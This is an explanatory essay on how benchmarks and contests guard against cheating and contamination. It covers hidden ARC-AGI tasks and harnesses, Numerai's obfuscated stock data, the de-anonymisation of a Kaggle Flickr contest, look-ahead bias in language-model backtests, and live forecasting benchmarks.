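0 0 1    0 0 1     1 0 0    1 0 0     0 1 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0 -> 0 0 1     0 0 0 -> 1 0 0     2 0 0 -> ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 0 1     0 0 2    2 2 2     0 0 0    ? ? ?
```

In the first example, a blue cell fills its column. In the second, a red cell also fills its row, and red covers blue where the two lines cross. In the test grid, blue should run down the middle column and red across the middle row, with a red cell in the centre. ARC Prize accepts an answer only if every cell is right, so a solver that put blue at the crossing would fail the task even though the other eight cells were right.

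A system can't look up the answer to a secret task like this, and two or three examples are too few for ordinary statistical learning. But the protection depends on how much the hidden rules differ from those in the practice material.

### Who sees the tasks

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, divides its tasks into public, semi-private and private sets. Anyone can download the public tasks. The organisers test commercial models on the semi-private tasks, which requires sending those tasks to the companies' servers. They require the companies not to keep the data but acknowledge that some tasks may leak over time. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private tasks, which determine the winners of the annual prize contest.

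Contestants submit a program to Kaggle, where it runs without internet access and on limited hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that had twelve hours on four L4 graphics processors for the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. These limits stop contestants from retrieving answers or calling a larger commercial model. But large models can still fit. Frieder used a model with 176 billion parameters by removing some of its components and storing others at three bits per number.

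ARC Prize's organisers acknowledged that by 2024 they had returned about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, few enough for adaptive overfitting to matter. In 2025, they moved the running leaderboard to the semi-private tasks and scored entries on the private ones only once, after the contest closed. Teams also had to publish their code before they received an official score on the private tasks.

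For its main leaderboard of commercial models, ARC Prize tests only models from companies whose model services bring in more than $10 million a month, reasoning that these companies are under commercial pressure to make their models generally useful. This is a weak safeguard, because a company could also train a model on puzzles without making it worse at anything customers pay for.

### Scores on the hidden tasks

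The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best contest score reached 53.5% in 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of the semi-private tasks at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) says the cheaper run drew 6 samples from the model and the more expensive run drew 1,024.

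ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but needs more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds on an average task, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the private tasks at 20 cents per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score a year later was 91.25%, and that four teams passed ARC Prize's 85% target.

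ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The agent gets no explanation of a game's aim or controls and has to discover both by acting. It loses points if it needs more actions than people do, which discourages trying everything. The designers ran random players through the games for up to a million steps to check that luck could not solve any level after the first.

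Frontier models scored below 1% in March. The scores in the table are from later in the year and depend heavily on the harness, which is the software that passes observations to a model and manages its memory. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The GPT-6 Astra figures are for the semi-private games and come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other figures come from Faisal.

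| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra's two scores are its best under each harness. At the same maximum effort setting, it scored 62.7% with one and 98.6% with the other. This gap can't come from leaked games or extra training, because the model and the games were the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one public game when it could keep its reasoning. No frontier model had got past the first level of that game with the official harness. The low scores of early 2026 may therefore have partly reflected how little the models could remember.

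ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things and publishes both results. This seems right, because the standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, while the adapter is closer to how customers would use the model.

### A perfect score on the public games

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* reports that a system called Tycho reached 100% on the public games on 29 July 2026. Two other systems had scored 99.9% and 99.0% earlier that month. Yet The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 had an official score of only 7.8%.

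Some of that difference could be overfitting. There are only 25 public games, and developers can replay them as often as they like while improving a harness. ARC Prize does not verify the community scores on them. In April, ARC Prize itself scored 95.3% on the same games with a "Human Intelligence Harness", into which it had built as much human intelligence as possible. Frontier models had scored below 1% the month before. A nearly perfect public score can therefore come mostly from the people who built the harness. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* cites ARC Prize's position that public scores are not a valid measure of progress, because developers can tune systems to the public games.

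Tycho's developers, however, describe a more general method, in which the system can have a second component write a program that simulates the game, test that program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Frieder's contest agents work similarly, testing hypotheses about a game's rules and saving the confirmed ones in files. They scored 75.56% on the contest's running leaderboard without training on the test games. So harnesses of this kind can help on unfamiliar games too, although the agents' score doesn't show how Tycho would do on them. The comparison with GPT-5.6's 7.8% is a poor estimate of overfitting, since the games and the harness both differed.

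ARC Prize compares a system's public and semi-private scores before verifying a submission. It accepts a difference of up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-2 limit looks too strict for its sets of about 120 tasks. If both sets were random draws, a system that solves half of all tasks without overfitting would exceed the limit by chance almost two-thirds of the time. The organisers matched the difficulty of the two sets, which should reduce the problem but not remove it. The ARC-AGI-3 limit is loose enough for a moderately overfitted system to pass.

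No such limit can detect practice that raises both scores equally, as in the MuSR experiment.

### Three ways to train for the format

A developer can prepare for the hidden tasks without seeing any of them by generating a very large number of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple loop:

1. Ask a model to invent new tasks in the ARC format.
2. Have it solve them.
3. Use a program to check the solutions.
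4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeat.

Developers can generate millions of synthetic puzzles for training. If the hidden tasks resemble the public ones, many hidden tasks will be close to something in the training data. The NVIDIA team that won the 2025 contest combined synthetic puzzles with a model of only 4 billion parameters.

ARC Prize believes that frontier models have had dense practice of this kind, whether or not their developers intended it. Its published evidence is a passage of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC or colours, but the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the benchmark's colour code. This shows that the model knew the format well, but not that Google had generated puzzles for training, because a model could learn the code from the public tasks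 and web pages about them.

Developers can also train a model while the test is running. Each hidden task comes with solved examples, and a program can use them to adjust the model's weights before it answers. The 53.5% score in 2024 relied on this technique, called test-time training. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde went further and trained a small model from scratch on both the public training puzzles and the solved examples from the evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The run took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the model solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

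The third option is to leave the model unchanged and build a harness for the benchmark. For ARC-AGI-2, the company Poetiq built one that has a language model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, corrects its errors and combines several attempts. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that when an observer objected that the harness was specific to ARC-AGI, Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was not.

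### Is this overfitting or learning?

Whether hidden tasks resist targeted training depends on what the score is supposed to show. If a system solves 90% of a private set it has never seen, that is good evidence it can solve new puzzles of the same kind, however its developer trained it. In this sense, the developer has not overfitted. But Chollet designed the benchmark to support a broader claim about how efficiently a system can learn something unfamiliar.

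Practising on a million puzzles can be called overfitting if the benchmark is meant to measure efficient learning, because the model does most of its learning before the test, where the benchmark doesn't count it. People need much less preparation. At least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task without prior training. If the model needs a million more puzzles for the next format, its score on this one is weak evidence that it learns efficiently. ARC Prize sees the same pattern elsewhere, arguing that today's reasoning models do well where they have enough knowledge of a subject and an exact way to check answers.

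Targeted training can also be defended. People get better at puzzles by practising too, and a solver still has to work out each hidden rule for itself. The case for test-time training is even stronger, because the system learns from the few examples it is given in each task. The organisers also publish training tasks for developers to use. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set, and Chollet replied that this was what the set was for.

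Changing the benchmark could help settle the matter, but the existing comparisons are hard to interpret. Vakde's method scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. That drop would fit a method that had learned only the easier rules, but ARC-AGI-2 is also harder for people. The released o3 model, at its medium setting, scored 53% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, far below the preview. The difference can't be attributed to less practice on ARC puzzles, because the released model was a different version and the preview's best score took an enormous amount of computing. The near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 are consistent with overfitting, but its games also required exploration and memory.

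ARC Prize writes that the ARC-AGI-3 games can't be memorised because the scored ones are hidden. This is true of individual games, but the ideas behind them may still be familiar. Vakde notes that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set also appears in the training set, so even a solver that doesn't cheat is mostly recombining familiar concepts. High scores on hidden tasks are therefore much better evidence that a solver can handle new puzzles of the same kind than that it has broader abilities.

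### What endless new versions can protect against

If hidden tasks become less effective with reuse, an organiser could have a program generate new ones for every test. Apple's GSM-Symbolic study did this for school mathematics by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and producing 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. All the models did worse when only the numbers changed, which suggests that some of them had partly memorised the originals. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on the generated problems, so it can't have lost more than about five points.

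Newer models also solved problems containing the study's irrelevant sentences, as long as the problems stayed clear. A model can therefore pass this kind of test having learned only school mathematics, which limits what the test can show about 2026 models.

A program could make 576 versions of the invented puzzle from earlier by replacing blue and red with any two of the nine colours other than black, in 72 ways, and turning or mirroring the grids in eight ways. It could make more by moving individual cells or enlarging the grids. A model that had memorised the original answer would fail nearly all of the 576. Practising on a few hundred of them would probably enable a model to pass the rest, but it might still be unable to solve a puzzle about counting shapes.

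Fresh versions therefore protect well against memorised answers, answer retrieval and adaptive overfitting, but not against a developer who trains on the generator's output or writes a similar generator. When the rules stay the same, that developer can practise on as many examples as the organiser can produce.

A large number of versions also does not make the benchmark a large sample of rules. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 puzzles from 20 rules, and a system solves every puzzle for half of the rules and none for the others. If the puzzles were independent, its score of 50% would have a standard error of half a percentage point. But as an estimate of the share of new rules the system could learn, the score has a standard error of about 11 points, because the sample contains only 20 rules.

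ARC-AGI-3 tried to ensure variety by having people invent each game. It also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This check catches near-copies but little else. Two games with 200-line solutions would pass if a single program solving both took 250 lines, even though the solutions could share 150 lines.

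Inventing new kinds of task takes far more work than changing the numbers in existing ones, and each version of ARC-AGI has lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 was five years old when the o3 preview scored 88% on its hidden tasks. Contestants passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 with limited hardware less than two years after its release. GPT-6 Astra, using the provider adapter, reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 about six months after the benchmark's release. Faster general progress in AI, as well as targeted training, may explain much of this trend. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than new uses of known ones.

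## What does hiding the meaning of the features prevent?

A benchmark on stock prices has to use past prices, which anyone can look up, but its organiser can hide what the data describe. Numerai, a hedge fund that runs a tournament on stock returns, did this for years. In November 2026 it switched to data that identify the stocks and dates, although most of the features still have no stated meaning.

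### How Numerai disguised its data

In the old data, each row described one stock in one week, or "era". The features were numerical facts about the stock at that time, such as its price relative to its earnings, but the column names did not identify them. The eras had no dates. Every stock received a new ID in each era, which Numerai considered necessary to prevent anyone from matching stocks across eras.

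Numerai also makes the values coarser. According to Numerai's *Data*, 1,017 of the features in the current release take only whole values from 0 to 4, with missing values set to 2.

The target is not the stock's raw return. In the simplest version of the calculation, the return rᵢ of stock i splits into two parts:

rᵢ = Σ bᵢₖ fₖ + eᵢ.

Here fₖ is the return on a broad driver, such as a country or a sector, bᵢₖ is the stock's exposure to that driver, and eᵢ is the residual, the part of the stock's return that remains. Numerai wants forecasts of the residual. Numerai's *Office Hours with Arbitrage*, a digest of participants' questions, gives the example of Apple rising 10% while US technology stocks rise 8%, which leaves a residual of 2%. Numerai then sorts the residuals into bins that hold the same proportions of stocks in every era, so the targets have the same spread in a volatile week as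 in a quiet one.

Numerai calls its data obfuscated rather than encrypted, because encryption implies a key. Someone with the key can recover encrypted data exactly, and to anyone else the data should look like noise. Numerai's data must keep their patterns so that models can learn from them, but those patterns may also reveal which stock the data describe. The company tried homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stay encrypted, but it turned one megabyte of data into 16 gigabytes.

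### What each step blocks

Without a name or a date, an entrant can't look up how the stock performed. Changing the IDs every week limits the damage if an entrant recognises a stock, because identifying it in one era doesn't identify it in the others. The changing IDs also stop a model from learning that a particular company tends to do well, which would look like skill on past data.

Removing the dates keeps entrants from joining the data to outside sources, such as news or oil prices, and from using hindsight. A developer who knew that an era came just before a crash could build a model that took less risk in that era. The residual target gives some further protection even if a date leaks, because knowing that the whole market fell in a certain month doesn't reveal which stocks fell more than similar ones.

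Numerai obfuscated its data so that it could give them away free, as well as to prevent cheating, which may not have been the main purpose. *From Dataset #1 to Dataset #2* explains that CrunchDAO, which runs similar contests, also changes each stock's ID every period. CrunchDAO's *Data page description* calls obfuscation the only way to let its community work on institutional data.

The stocks stay anonymous only if entrants don't know how the organiser calculated the features. Anyone who could compute the same features from public data could identify almost every stock by its combination of values. Ten features with five equally full bins each allow 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, and the world has only tens of thousands of listed companies. Real features are correlated, so an attacker would need more than ten, but Numerai supplies over a thousand.

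Even raw trading records can identify a company. Challenge Data, a French contest site, hosted a competition in which entrants had to identify the stock behind an anonymous series of orders and trades. The organisers expected clues such as the typical gap between buying and selling prices, the usual order size and the frequency of trades.

### How a team re-identified a social network

The organisers of Kaggle's 2011 Social Network Challenge replaced users' names with random numbers to prevent cheating, but the disguise failed. The data were a network of 1.13 million users and 7.2 million links. A link meant that one user had listed another as a friend. The organisers mixed 4,480 real links they had held back with 4,480 fake ones, and asked entrants to estimate how likely each was to be real.

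During the contest, participants learned on the forum that the network came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. In *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011) describe how they downloaded a large part of Flickr's network and matched it to the contest network.

They began with the most popular accounts, because these were nearly the same in both networks. Of the 30 accounts with the most incoming links in each, 27 matched. To work out which was which, they measured how much the followers of any two popular accounts overlapped:

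similarity = |X ∩ Y| / √(|X| · |Y|),

where X and Y are the two sets of followers. Any pair of accounts had about the same similarity in both networks, so the pattern of similarities worked like a fingerprint. They identified ten accounts by inspecting these numbers by eye.

They then used the accounts they had identified to identify others. For each unknown account, they looked at its links to identified accounts and searched Flickr for the account with the most similar links. In the first pass, they accepted a match only if the two accounts had at least four identified neighbours in common and their similarity was at least 0.5 and at least 0.2 higher than the next candidate's. This gave about 120,000 matches, of which 99.3% were correct. After a second pass, they had identified both users for 64.7% of the test links, with 95.2% accuracy, and could check on Flickr whether those links existed.

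For the final entry, they kept only their more confident identifications and added cases in which every plausible match gave the same answer. They trained an ordinary prediction model on the answers they had recovered and used it to predict the remaining 24.3% of the links.

The entry beat 118 other teams with an AUC of 0.981. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen real link receives a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. The runners-up reached 0.969 by prediction alone, so the final scores looked like those of two good models. On the links that Narayanan and colleagues had to predict, their AUC was only 0.881, although these links were harder than average. They told the organisers about their method once they had a clear lead, and the organisers accepted it.

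A less open team could have hidden the attack. Narayanan and colleagues thought a ban on outside data was necessary but not sufficient. Requiring winners to hand over their code, as the Netflix Prize did, would catch an entry that relied only on re-identification, but it might miss a team that trained a large model on the recovered test answers and submitted it as ordinary machine learning. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee but would restrict the kinds of models entrants could use.

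The attack worked so well because the answers already existed on Flickr. An entrant who identified the companies in a historical stock test could likewise look up the returns. In a live round, the returns would not exist yet, so identifying the companies might help with the forecast but would not supply the answer.

### Does hindsight inflate a backtest?

A language model may remember what happened after an old headline, just as it may remember the answers to forecasting questions about past events. Researchers have tested how this affects backtests by comparing results with and without company names.

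In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether each of about 311,000 headlines was good or bad news for a company's stock. A simulated strategy bought the stocks with good news and bet against those with bad news, usually for one day. The researchers then replaced the company's name and products with "Blahblahblah" and repeated the test. The table gives the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percent), ignoring trading costs. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021.

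| Headlines | Period | Names shown | Names removed | p-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | 2015 to September 2021 | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Collected from the web | October 2021 to 2022 | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | 2015 to September 2021 | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Thomson Reuters | October 2021 to 2022 | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Removing the names raised returns in the earlier period, when it should have lowered them if memory of the outcomes had been the main influence. Glasserman and Lin attribute this to a "distraction effect", in which general knowledge about a company interferes with the reading of the headline. One headline said that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 classified this as bad news for Allergan when the name was included and as good news when it was removed. The stock rose 6% at first, but the deal collapsed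 six months later. The "bad news" answer may have reflected memory of the collapse, which was irrelevant to a one-day bet.

The comparison shows only the net effect of memory and distraction, so memory could still have raised returns while distraction lowered them by more. Glasserman and Lin also suggest that most of the distraction came from knowledge of the future, because the differences were no longer significant after the cutoff. This is doubtful for the Thomson Reuters headlines, where the gap grew from 3.1 to 6.2 basis points and lost significance only because the later period had 314 trading days, compared with 1,695 in the earlier one.

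The algorithm also hid the names only partly. In one of their examples, it removed "Microsoft" and "Xbox" from a headline but left "Halo Infinite", the name of a Microsoft game. GPT-3.5 might have missed such a clue, but newer models are more likely to recognise it.

Other evidence does show models using hindsight. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Sarkar and Vafa, who found that models used hindsight when assessing companies' risks from earnings call transcripts. Telling the model to use only information available at the time did not completely solve the problem. The 2025 paper therefore swaps names between texts so that a model can't connect them to real events, but acknowledges that this distorts the texts' meaning.

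Hiding a company more thoroughly removes more of the evidence a forecaster needs. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) strips people, places, industries, products, dates and every number from a text, then tests whether the company is still identifiable. If it is, a language model paraphrases the text, and later rounds mask it more aggressively. With the numbers removed, "profits fell by 40%" would become "profits fell".

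Numerical data have the same problem. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) replaces names with codes and runs each prompt in both versions, but warns that market value and sector together can identify most of the largest companies.

*Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) uses a language model to score analysts' reports, which often state the price the analyst expects a stock to reach. It scores the reports in four versions: unmasked, without the company's identity, without this target price, and without either. Comparing the versions can show whether a result depends on the model's prior knowledge of the company or on an answer stated in the report.

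### Overfitting to answers that entrants already have

Hiding the meaning of the features does not stop entrants from overfitting to labelled historical data. Numerai gives entrants the targets for past eras, and they can test as many models on that data as they like. Numerai advises entrants to check a model against the validation data essentially once, but it has no way to enforce this.

The validation data also contain less information than their size suggests. They begin in January 2019, which gives about 400 weekly eras with finished targets by December 2026. But each target covers the next 60 business days, or 12 weeks, so neighbouring eras mostly measure the same returns, and there are only about 33 separate periods. If an entrant tries 100 independent models with no skill, the best will have an average score about 2.5 standard errors above zero, or 2.5/√33 = 0.44 times the standard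 deviation of its scores across periods. It would score above zero in about two periods out of three.

Numerai once tried to stop entrants from training on its validation data. In the tournament's early years, according to FastML's *Revisiting Numerai*, a model had to beat a constant guess of 50% in most of 12 validation eras. Entrants had the answers for those eras, so they could pass easily by training on them. Numerai responded with a "concordance" test, which checked whether a model's predictions all seemed to come from the same distribution. It no longer treats the practice as cheating, and Numerai's *v5.0 Dataset* (2024) describes the validation file as data for validating or training a model.

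Numerai stopped giving scores on a hidden historical test set because entrants had used the fast, detailed feedback to reverse-engineer the features. The company does not explain how they did it, but one possible method is to submit a single feature as the prediction. The score would then show how stocks with a high value of that feature performed in the hidden period. An entrant could compare this with the public record of how cheap stocks or fast-rising stocks performed, which might suggest what the feature measures and when the period was. Numerai later released the answers for eras it had kept as a hidden test.

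### Why a bet on both sides must not pay

Numerai defends against weak or overfitted models mainly through the stakes that entrants place in its cryptocurrency, NMR. Richard Craib, Numerai's founder, warned that if the tournament ever became easier than the stock market, "then there is an attack".

To see why, suppose an entrant stakes 100 NMR on a set of predictions, p, and another 100 on their exact opposite, 1 − p. If p has a correlation of c with the target, 1 − p has a correlation of −c. Under the rules described by mandelliant__ (2020), in *OHwA S01E04*, a write-up of an interview with Craib, the payout on a stake S was

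S · c / 0.2,

with c limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. If c is 0.04, the entrant gains 20 NMR on one stake and loses 20 on the other. The total is zero whatever c is, so the entrant can't make money without skill.

Any payment that doesn't depend on skill breaks this balance. If every stake earned 1% interest, the entrant would collect 2 NMR per round without risk. Insurance against losses, which some participants had asked for, would have a similar effect. If Numerai refunded half of every loss, the entrant would gain 20 NMR and lose 10 whether c was 0.04 or −0.04. Numerai therefore keeps gains and losses symmetric. It also pays in proportion to the stake rather than per person, so entrants gain nothing by splitting a stake between several accounts.

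Stakes make overfitting expensive, but they don't prevent it, because entrants can stake on an overfitted model without realizing it is overfitted. Craib said in 2020 that people who staked performed "quite a lot better" than those who did not. Some of that difference is probably because people stake on models that have already done well.

### Rewards for adding something new

With stakes alone, entrants could earn money by copying a good model, but copies don't help a fund that combines everyone's forecasts. Numerai first addressed this with an originality rule, which required a submission to have a correlation below 0.95 with every earlier one in the round. FastML reports that this led to a race to submit first, because a simple model took about ten seconds to train and the entrant with the fastest internet connection could get it in before the others.

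Numerai now also rewards a model's contribution to the combined forecast, which is an average weighted by stakes. In the version that mandelliant__ describes, Numerai calculated the contribution as follows:

1. Draw a random 67% of the stakers.
2. Score their combined forecast with the model included, as if it had an average stake.
3. Remove the model and score the forecast again.
4. Take the difference, repeat the process 300 times and average the results.

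A copy of the combined forecast earns almost nothing, however accurate it is. This works well against copying, but it makes the score a poor measure of ability, because a model's contribution can fall when other entrants submit similar forecasts, even if its accuracy is unchanged.

When participants found ways to exploit the payout formula, Numerai changed the rules, and it reserves the right to cancel earnings from abuse. A hedge fund can change its rules more easily than a benchmark can, because a benchmark needs a fixed procedure for people to compare scores over time. Changes made for other reasons also interrupt this comparison. For example, Numerai switched to a new payout target for rounds from 28 August 2026, and the new dataset followed on 6 November.

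### What entrants lose when the data have no meaning

Hiding what the features mean lets people with no knowledge of finance take part, but it also prevents experts from using what they know. An entrant who can see that a column measures debt can discard a pattern that makes no economic sense. When the columns are unnamed, entrants can judge a pattern by almost nothing except past performance, so they lose one protection against overfitting. Changing the IDs also prevents entrants from building models that track a company over time.

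Numerai also selects and cleans the features, fills in missing values and defines the target. Entrants can't easily check whether a strange value is an error, or decide that a different quantity would be more useful to predict.

Numerai's sister contest, Signals, leaves more of this work to entrants. They know which stocks they are predicting and bring their own data, as Numerai's *Overview* explains. The Signals sample features in Numerai's *Data* have plain names, such as the ratio of book value to price. Entrants' freedom to use their own data makes scoring harder. Numerai's *Introducing Alpha* describes a signal that predicts returns well, but only among small companies whose shares are hard to trade.

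The two contests now share their basic data. Numerai's *v6.0 Dataset* (2026) lists 1,040 features and "real stock identifiers". In the sample on Numerai's home page, Apple and Nvidia appear by ticker in rows dated 3 January 2003, while the columns still have names like "feature_intelligence_1". These names now hide less, because an entrant can rank the stocks by a published ratio on a given date and look for a column with the same order.

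Entrants can also use outside data and hindsight again. A model that favours Nvidia will look excellent on the historical data, even if its developer had no reason to expect the company's rise. The May 2026 rounds in NumeraiAgentBench's *Activity Feed* (2026) took place before the change, so the AI agents in them worked without company names or dates.

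## What changes when the answers do not yet exist?

One team could cheat in Kaggle's social network contest because the real links were already on Flickr. An organiser can prevent this by asking about something that has not happened yet, such as next month's petrol price. This also prevents contamination, answer retrieval and theft of the answer key, because no answers exist yet. Entrants can't adaptively overfit to the questions either, since they get no score on them until their forecasts are final. They can still submit many forecasts and advertise the best one, or exploit the scoring formula.

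This protection depends on the organiser recording when each forecast arrives, because an entrant could backdate a private record. A central record also stops entrants from writing ten forecasts and showing only the one that came true. Forecasts also have to be final at the deadline, although developers may keep changing their models for later questions.

The hardest condition to guarantee is that nobody connected with an entrant already knows or controls the outcome. In spring 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus asked AI systems whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. OpenAI's executives could decide the answer and know it before anyone else. That would matter if OpenAI, or anyone with inside information, entered the contest.

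### Proteins whose structures nobody has published

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has worked this way every two years since 1994. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, which biologists want to predict from the chain's sequence. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have determined but not yet released. The organisers publish the sequences, research groups submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results without knowing which group made each one.

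*Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that 56 laboratory groups from 15 countries offered 103 structures for the 2024 round, CASP16. DeepMind's AlphaFold2 had made its breakthrough two rounds earlier, and the blind procedure is a large part of why that result was convincing. Predicting protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, remained harder. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy.

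CASP meets the last condition only in part, because the laboratory may already have the structure when the predictions are due. It is closer to a secret test used for a very short time, and it relies on the laboratories to keep the structures secret. But entrants can't find the answers in published data, and the organisers don't have to protect a test set for years.

### Questions that renew themselves

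*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that automatically generates questions about future events and regularly replaces them. The original set had 1,000 questions. By autumn 2025, a new round of 500 started every two weeks, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger). Half are market questions, taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price acts as a probability. The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling templates from public databases. An example is whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over a 30-day period.

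Each answer is a probability, which ForecastBench grades with the Brier score. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is (p − y)². Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The human comparison comes from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, differed from the superforecasters with a p-value of 0.41. This is only weak evidence of parity, because a high p-value can also come from too little data. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions have resolved, and those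 count for half of their overall score.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus runs its FutureEval tournaments three times a year. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus gave the bots only 90 minutes to answer each question and hid the professionals' forecasts from them.

The main result compares a team of the ten best bots with the team of Pros. For a yes/no question that resolves Yes, the bots' score is

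100 × ln(p_bots / p_Pros),

where each p is the team's combined probability of Yes. If the bots gave 60% and the Pros 66%, the bots would score −9.5. Metaculus picks the bot team on the questions that the Pros did not answer. Otherwise, the team would partly consist of bots that had been lucky on the very questions used for the comparison.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the score for every season in which Pros took part. The last confidence interval in the table is calculated from the p-value Wilson reports.

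| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was 0.3%. Both teams answer the same questions, so a hard season hurts both, although an easy one would leave less room for a gap. The improvement since 2025 is too large to be noise. A true gap of five points either way would fit the summer data, so the result does not show that the teams are equal. Individual Pros still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots together.

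### How a backtest leaks the future

Developers who don't want to wait months for a new model's results usually run a backtest instead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways that knowledge of the outcome can leak into a backtest.

The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal the answers. Researchers building one in 2025 might ask, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, because they know she died in 2022. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so in 2025 the only answer anyone could have confirmed was No. A model that knows when the test takes place can deduce this without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be deduced this way. They recommend using a question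 only if researchers could have confirmed either answer by the time they built the test.

Questions written from old news articles have a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand. On yes/no questions from the same dataset, even weak classifiers that used such clues were right more than 80% of the time.

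Date-restricted web searches also leak information from after the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to the months before October 2024. One result was dated January but mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize the group won that October. Filtering out such pages doesn't fully solve the problem, because search engines also rank old pages by current interests. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. A fixed archive with a simple word-matching search would be safer but would find less.

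The model itself may contain information from after its stated training cutoff. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, and the model normally answered that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. This suggests that the model had later information but doesn't prove it, because in October newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting, and the date could have been a guess. A model's release date is a more reliable limit, as long as nobody updates the model or its instructions afterwards.

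Even a backtest without leaked answers can favour newer models. The forecasting company FutureSearch compared models whose cutoffs ranged from June 2025 to May 2026 on events in spring 2026. It found no sign that the outcomes had leaked to Claude Opus 5, but acknowledged that a model trained closer to the events has better background knowledge and can search more precisely.

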